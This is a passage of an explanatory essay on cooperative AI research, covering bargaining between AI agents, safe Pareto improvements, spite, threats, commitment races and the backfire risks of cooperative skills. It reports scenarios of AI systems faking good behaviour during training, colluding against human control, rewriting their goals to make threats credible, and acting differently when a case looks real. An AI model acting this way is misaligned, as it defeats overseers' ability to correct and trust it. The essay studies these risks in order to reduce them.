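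The principal could also be tempted to abuse the arrangement by making higher demands, since a failed negotiation no longer hurts. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks, and expects other parties to take part only if doing so doesn't raise the demands they face. One possible test is whether an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part.

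But an agent could pass this test and still be too aggressive. It might demand 60 per cent whatever the other side does, even though it would have demanded only 50 had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which test is right. The answer affects whether the principal should set the demands beforehand or leave them to an agent that already has the surrogate goal, because only the agent has something to lose from surrogate threats.

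*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when self-interested principals would adopt a change that would help everyone. In its example, two assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both principals get 0. This can happen if each principal expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, so both submit firm demands.

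DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program still makes its original demand. If the demands clash, and both programs are willing to renegotiate and propose the same replacement, they use it. In this example, they could fall back on slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal does at least as well by adding this step to its program, whatever the program demands, provided the principal believes that others won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

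Agents could still disagree about which replacement to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, each principal can safely accept a replacement that guarantees its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for everyone. In the meeting example, the guaranteed payoff is 1. A principal would get the same by giving in completely, so offering it doesn't reward the other side for bargaining harder. The guarantee prevents the worst result, but the principals may still miss a better one.

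The assumption about punishment may fail, because an agent might treat willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness and demand more from anyone who shows it. The proofs also assume that the principals choose their programs independently, but in practice one may announce its program first. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

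### How far a neural network can be read

Most of these results assume that agents can read and understand each other's programs, but a language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers rather than readable instructions. Checking whether two models are identical is easy if both owners share their files, but competitors have good reason not to. Ben would also need to know that the file Ana showed him is the one running, with the same prompt and tools.

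Proving what a large model will do is much harder, and Duclaux and colleagues call the gap between their small programs and language models a main obstacle. They expect tools for examining a model's internal workings to help. Without such tools, Ben can only test Ana's model on sample cases, and the model may behave differently when it detects that a case is real.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this weakness can remove the entire benefit. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the pure equilibria (those in which no player randomises) have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the server game, that means mutual defection.

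Partial knowledge can be useful if it reveals something about behaviour. In further simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program an imperfect signal of which of the eight programs it faced. A program cooperated only if its confidence that the other was one it would cooperate with reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, full cooperation became possible once a signal based on behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about the other program. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the signal had to remove 48 per cent, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the eight programs chosen, so they don't show how well anyone would need to understand a language model.

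A language model could avoid the problem by writing a short program to make the decision for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit programs and examined how well the models could predict what other programs would do. Some of the programs were cooperative, but others were deceptive even though their code was readable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of another player's code, which is more practical than searching for proofs but less certain.

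The three-prompt method for surrogate goals also puts part of an agent's behaviour into ordinary code. An attacker who could inspect that code would know that the model never receives the original threat when it decides whether to give in. The attacker would still have to trust the model to recognise and rewrite threats correctly.

Short programs would suit Ana and Ben's dispute, since submitting jobs one at a time is easy to express in code. But each must also be sure that the other's program actually controls the jobs. The server's operator could guarantee this by running both programs. Ana and Ben would then depend on an outsider again, but the operator would only have to run their code, not judge who broke a promise.

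## Would this research make a difference to advanced AI?

Safe Pareto improvements and programs that read each other are difficult ideas, but people came up with them, and AI systems that reason better than people could presumably come up with such ideas too. If so, the most powerful systems would need the least help from today's researchers.

### Finding the better deal unaided

One argument for this optimism goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has the right to do what, the parties should reach an efficient outcome, and who holds the right affects only who pays whom. Suppose Ben's agent always submits its jobs one at a time, but Ana's agent could flood the server. Ana would then gain 1 point and Ben would lose 2. The server keeps running whether or not Ana has the right to flood it. If she does, Ben can pay her 1.5 not to, which leaves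 both 0.5 better off. If she needs Ben's permission, she would have to pay him at least 2 for something worth 1 to her, so she doesn't ask.

Bargaining between people takes time and lawyers, and both sides bluff. Advanced AI systems could bargain in seconds, and they might be able to prove their claims and bind themselves to their promises. They would also have more to gain from a deal if their conflicts were more destructive, because in Fearon's model the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined losses from it. Allan Dafoe called this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", according to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

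Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might even rewrite its own goals to become a better bargaining partner, and note that this could also help it make threats. In the earlier extortion example, the attacker loses 5 by destroying the firm's data, so its threat is empty unless it can commit itself to carrying it out. If it changed its goals so that it valued the destruction itself at 6, it would gain 1 by carrying out the threat. The firm would then have reason to pay, provided it could observe the change.

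*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an EA Forum post, uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with clashing goals overwhelmingly end up helping each other, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. But even a very high rate of peaceful outcomes is not reassuring if one failure could be catastrophic. If each dispute has a 99 per cent chance of ending peacefully, the chance of at least one fight in a hundred independent disputes is 63 per cent.

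### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton and colleagues describe two ways advanced systems could end up in conflict. The systems might lose nothing by fighting, by their own standards, so that no deal is better for all of them. Or they might become capable of a damaging conflict before they are able to avoid it.

Spite is an example of the first. In the dispute over a prize of 100, fighting is worth 30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 30 and 70. Now suppose each agent subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. To A, fighting is then worth 30 − 30*s*, and a share of *x* is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). The same holds for B, and the width of the bargaining range falls from 40 to

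40(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

If *s* is 0.5, only splits that give A between about 43 and 57 are acceptable to both. If *s* is 1, no split is better for both than fighting, so greater intelligence would not help such agents find one.

The second possibility includes Fearon's problems of private information and broken promises. Systems that can prove what they know and bind themselves to promises could avoid many of these conflicts, but Clifton and colleagues see two barriers. The first is that adopting the technology needed for cooperation may be risky for any system while several are rapidly gaining power at once. For example, a system that opens its code to let a rival verify a promise may also reveal how to attack it. The second is that proving what a complicated program will do may remain computationally difficult even for very capable systems.

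Two agents may make incompatible demands even if they can prove and promise anything. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and name their demands at the same moment. If the demands total more than 100, they fight and each gets 30. A thinks B will ask for 40 with probability 0.7 and for 50 otherwise. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 to A, compared with 50 for demanding half. If B has the same beliefs about A, both demand 60 and they fight. Each reasoned correctly from its beliefs, which it could have formed through experience with earlier partners.

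A more intelligent agent might try to predict the other's demand, but that demand depends on what the other expects the first agent to demand. As in the laptop sale, every split in the bargaining range is a Nash equilibrium, so rationality alone does not determine which one to choose. Symmetry suggests 50 each in this example, but many disputes are not symmetrical, and in those, respected standards of fairness imply different splits.

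Capable agents might still come to share a standard by thinking about fairness. At a summer school in August 2026, Caspar Oesterheld proposed work to improve how language models reason about fair bargaining and equilibrium selection. He also recommended work on interventions such as safe Pareto improvements (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026).

Becoming more intelligent may also not help an agent that has already bound itself, which is the danger in a commitment race. Suppose an agent commits this year to rejecting any share below 70, and next year a much more capable version of it realises that its rival has made the same commitment. If the new version can cancel the commitment, the rival had little reason to believe it. If it can't, the two will fight even though both now understand the mistake. An agent could avoid this by including an exception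 for conflicting commitments, but it has to think of the exception before it commits. It therefore matters a lot whether AI systems learn to bargain wisely before they can bind themselves irrevocably.

### What the newest models suggest

So far, greater capability seems to help most with conflicts that arise from misunderstanding. In Anthropic's server fights, the agents at first mistook one another's work for sabotage, and the newest models reached truces far more often than older ones. More intelligent models also did better when agents had to pool information. But in one-shot social dilemmas, where the payoffs are clear and there is little to misunderstand, reasoning has mostly made models defect more.

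An AI system may also know what to do and still not do it. Anthropic writes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not proof, but thinks they lack a disposition to act on this knowledge without being prompted. Better training might instil that disposition, but the improvement would then come from people working on the problem, not from general capability alone.

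None of these tests involved irrevocable commitments or conflict between systems from rival developers, so they provide little evidence about the conflicts that most worry Clifton and colleagues. But they give some reason to doubt that every kind of cooperation will improve as models improve.

### Alignment first

Someone could accept all of this and still think researchers should work on alignment first. If AI systems end up with goals that people don't share, peace between them may not help people. It could even be worse than conflict, because systems that cooperate well could join forces against human control. Vanessa Kosoy argued in the debate with Critch that if alignment succeeds, people will have capable assistants that can study conflict much faster than today's researchers. On this view, an extra researcher should work on alignment whether it is more likely to succeed or fail.

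Clifton and colleagues reply by looking at both outcomes. In their terms, an AI system has "intent alignment" if it tries to do what its overseers want. They ask whether such systems could still cause "unendorsed" conflict, meaning conflict that the people in charge would have rejected on reflection when they deployed the system. This can happen only if the system either lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands what its overseers want, and consulting the overseers also fails to prevent the conflict.

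A system could misunderstand how bad its overseers think a particular conflict would be, or how they would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. Suppose an AI agent is bargaining for Ana, and a rival offers it 40 per cent of a disputed prize. Whether the agent should refuse depends on how much Ana is willing to lose for the sake of fairness, and she may never have thought about that.

The agent could ask her, but Clifton and colleagues describe cases in which asking would not be enough. Developers may already have chosen a design that can't make or verify the necessary commitments. Long contact with AI systems may have unintentionally distorted the overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe may have left them unable to intervene.

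Their definition leaves out some of the failures this field studies. In the server game, Ana would approve of her agent's decision to flood the server, since cooperating would leave her worse off whatever Ben's agent did. The result is bad for both Ana and Ben, but not clearly unendorsed. Better assistants would not be enough here either, unless Ana and Ben could bind their agents or change the payoffs. The case for contracts and other institutions is therefore partly separate from the argument about advanced systems that misjudge what their overseers want.

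Clifton and colleagues accept much of the argument for waiting. They recommend setting aside questions that aligned assistants could answer later and focusing on how to use those assistants safely. They suggest a manual that would help overseers train systems not to lock in bad commitments before anyone understands the consequences. It might even include advice to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. Overseers need this advice before the assistants start making decisions.

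### If alignment fails, or one system dominates

If alignment fails, developers will find it hard to teach an AI system subtle rules of bargaining, because the system will not be trying to do what they want. Clifton and colleagues think developers may still be able to achieve the cruder goal of not training systems in ways that reward spite.

Suppose developers train two security systems in a shared environment and keep whichever scores higher. Normally, the first would score 50 and the second 52. If the first can give up 3 points to lower the second's score by 10, it wins by 47 to 42. Repeatedly selecting systems this way could produce one that aims to harm others, whatever its other goals. Scoring each system on its own results removes this incentive, even if developers can't predict what goals the systems will acquire.

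Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. An observer might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another, even if the observer could hardly have predicted everything people would come to care about. They think such training has to happen early. Once a misaligned system understands that it is being trained, it may behave well only to get through training, and rewards may then no longer change its goals. It is also uncertain whether spite towards one training partner would carry over to others.

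The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 for a related study of how models acquire goals such as spite. The project tests whether more examples of spiteful behaviour in a model's training data make the model more likely to develop spite during later reinforcement learning.

Cooperation could also help people if only some AI systems are misaligned. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, hope that cooperating systems could restrain one that seeks power. This requires most of the powerful systems to be aligned, so cooperation complements alignment but can't replace it.

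The research matters least if one system quickly becomes more powerful than all the others combined, since it would have no equal to bargain with. Even then, rivals might compete before one wins, and their commitments or attacks could do lasting damage. People who share control of the dominant system could also disagree about how to use it. But someone who expects a single system to take over within days has good reason to prefer work on that system's alignment.

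### The special weight of threats

Clifton and colleagues note that work on conflict seems more important to people who prioritize preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. A misaligned system that kills everyone because it needs their resources has no reason to cause suffering for its own sake, but a threat works best when it targets what the victim most wants to avoid. If the victim cares about suffering, the most effective threat may be to create a great deal of it. Bargaining can fail even between systems that would rather not carry out their threats.

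Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance that an AI system carries out a threat on an enormous scale. If the carried-out threat is 100 times as bad as extinction, the two contribute equally to the expected harm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, it contributes ten times as much. There is no evidence from which to estimate the smaller probability, so the comparison depends heavily on moral judgement and guesswork. It also doesn't show that researchers can make such threats less likely.

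People who prioritize preventing outcomes worse than extinction have a reason to study conflict even if they expect alignment to fail. Clifton and colleagues argue that reducing spite in a misaligned system might prevent such outcomes. This matters little to someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as any outcome could be.

### The same skills make better threats

The research could do harm even if it succeeds, a possibility Dafoe and colleagues raised when they proposed the field. An agent that understands others can cooperate with them more easily, but it can also find their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe can use that skill to deceive them. The ability to commit makes threats credible as well as promises, and knowledge of how institutions work could help someone manipulate them.

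The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, also discusses the ability to punish, which can enforce a social norm or support extortion. Opponent shaping, which means steering what other agents learn, can likewise lead them to cooperate or submit. The course warns that a misaligned system with such influence would be much more dangerous than one without it. It therefore advises great care in developing these skills until researchers are confident that they can solve alignment, which concedes part of the argument for putting alignment first.

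Cooperation can harm outsiders even without threats or lies. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trade. They add that a country may become more dangerous to its rivals as it becomes more united. If AI systems become much better at cooperating with one another than with people, people in general could be the outsiders who are harmed.

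These risks are hard to avoid by teaching only the harmless part of cooperation. For example, a contract helps two parties cooperate because each accepts punishment if it breaks the agreement. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that competition between groups is a good way to train cooperative skills, as it seems to have been in human history, but agents trained in rival teams would probably learn to coerce as well.

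Despite this, they propose that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate are usually good overall. Cooperation benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. They add that larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation have tended to prevail through history, as tribes gave way to cities and then states.

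The chess comparison fits coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another, but not a commitment race, in which equal gains in the power to commit can leave both sides worse off. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that their argument is weaker for destructive capabilities, but suggest that deterrence often restrains their use too, as with nuclear weapons. Deterrence is less reassuring for AI systems that might react to a false alarm before anyone can stop them.

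The gains may also not be widely shared. If only rich companies can afford the best negotiating agents, everyone else may get worse deals. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 summer school, Lewis Hammond called "agentic inequality" a promising research topic.

### Favouring cooperation over coercion

Differential technology development means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. For example, seat belts save more lives if they arrive before fast cars. In cooperative AI, it would mean finding skills and tools that help cooperation more than coercion.

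Dafoe and colleagues suggest contracts that every party must accept as one possible way to limit extortion. An extortionist needs to commit to its threat without the victim's consent, so a system that enforces only agreements signed by both sides helps it less. Such contracts still don't protect outsiders. If two shops signed one to fix prices, their customers would have no say in it.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest non-binding messages that take no resources to send, since an agent can ignore any that don't help it. This protects the agent only if it recognises bad messages. Agents may fail to do so, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it paid fraudulent wholesalers. Trusted hardware that verifies observations seems safer, since it helps honest agents prove what they saw without making lies more convincing.

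Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a concern that applies to all safety research. If a method improves a safety score by making a model more capable in general, its overall effect is unclear, because a more capable model can also do more harm. They call this gain in general capability a "capabilities externality". They include cooperative AI among the areas worth working on, provided the work avoids this side effect, and recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety.

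A model could get better at managing the shared pasture in GovSim because it has become more inclined to show restraint, or because it has become better at planning. A model that plans better might also be better at planning a cyberattack. If a training method raised GovSim scores but left scores on ordinary planning tests unchanged, that would be better evidence of a gain in safety than a higher GovSim score alone.

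Cooperative AI research may add little to general capabilities, because the field is small and AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve them. It could make a larger difference to specialised skills that fewer people study, such as making credible threats. A test of general capability could completely miss the harm from improving these skills.

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, aims to develop practical tests of coercive capabilities in AI systems and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave her 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026, the first grant in its programme for early-career researchers. Claims that a method favours cooperation are mostly theoretical without such tests, which researchers could use to check whether a method that improves cooperation also improves coercion.

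### Choosing what to study

Researchers often choose problems by importance, neglectedness (how few others are working on them) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cooperative AI their highest rating for importance and neglectedness but their lowest for tractability, and called these ratings rough estimates. They consider a problem more tractable once it has measurable benchmarks on which researchers are making progress. Since 2022 the field has gained benchmarks such as GovSim and CoopEval, so the tractability rating may now be too low, although agents that score better in games may not be safer in practice.

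The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call for grant applications gave high priority to evaluating the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation, meaning what agents can do and what they tend to do, according to its *Prioritisation*. An agent that can make a credible threat but never does needs different safeguards from one that threatens whenever it expects to gain. Hammond's 2026 recommendations also included tests of how agents interact and ways to detect and prevent collusion.

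Clifton and colleagues favour technical work on stopping aligned systems from making disastrous bargaining decisions early on, and on finding out how preferences such as spite arise and how to prevent them. Both could benefit from experiments on current language models, including studies of the feedback people give these models in conflicts. They think alignment research may be the better way to reduce conflict, and argue only that their own topics deserve some of the effort.

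These priorities lean towards measuring and preventing harm, which seems less risky than making agents more persuasive or better at making binding commitments. The Cooperative AI Foundation admits that nobody has yet worked out clearly what differential development should mean for the field. It advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before they pursue or publish risky work, because publication is often irreversible. The same advice applies to evaluations, since a developer could use a good test of coercive skill to train an agent to coerce.
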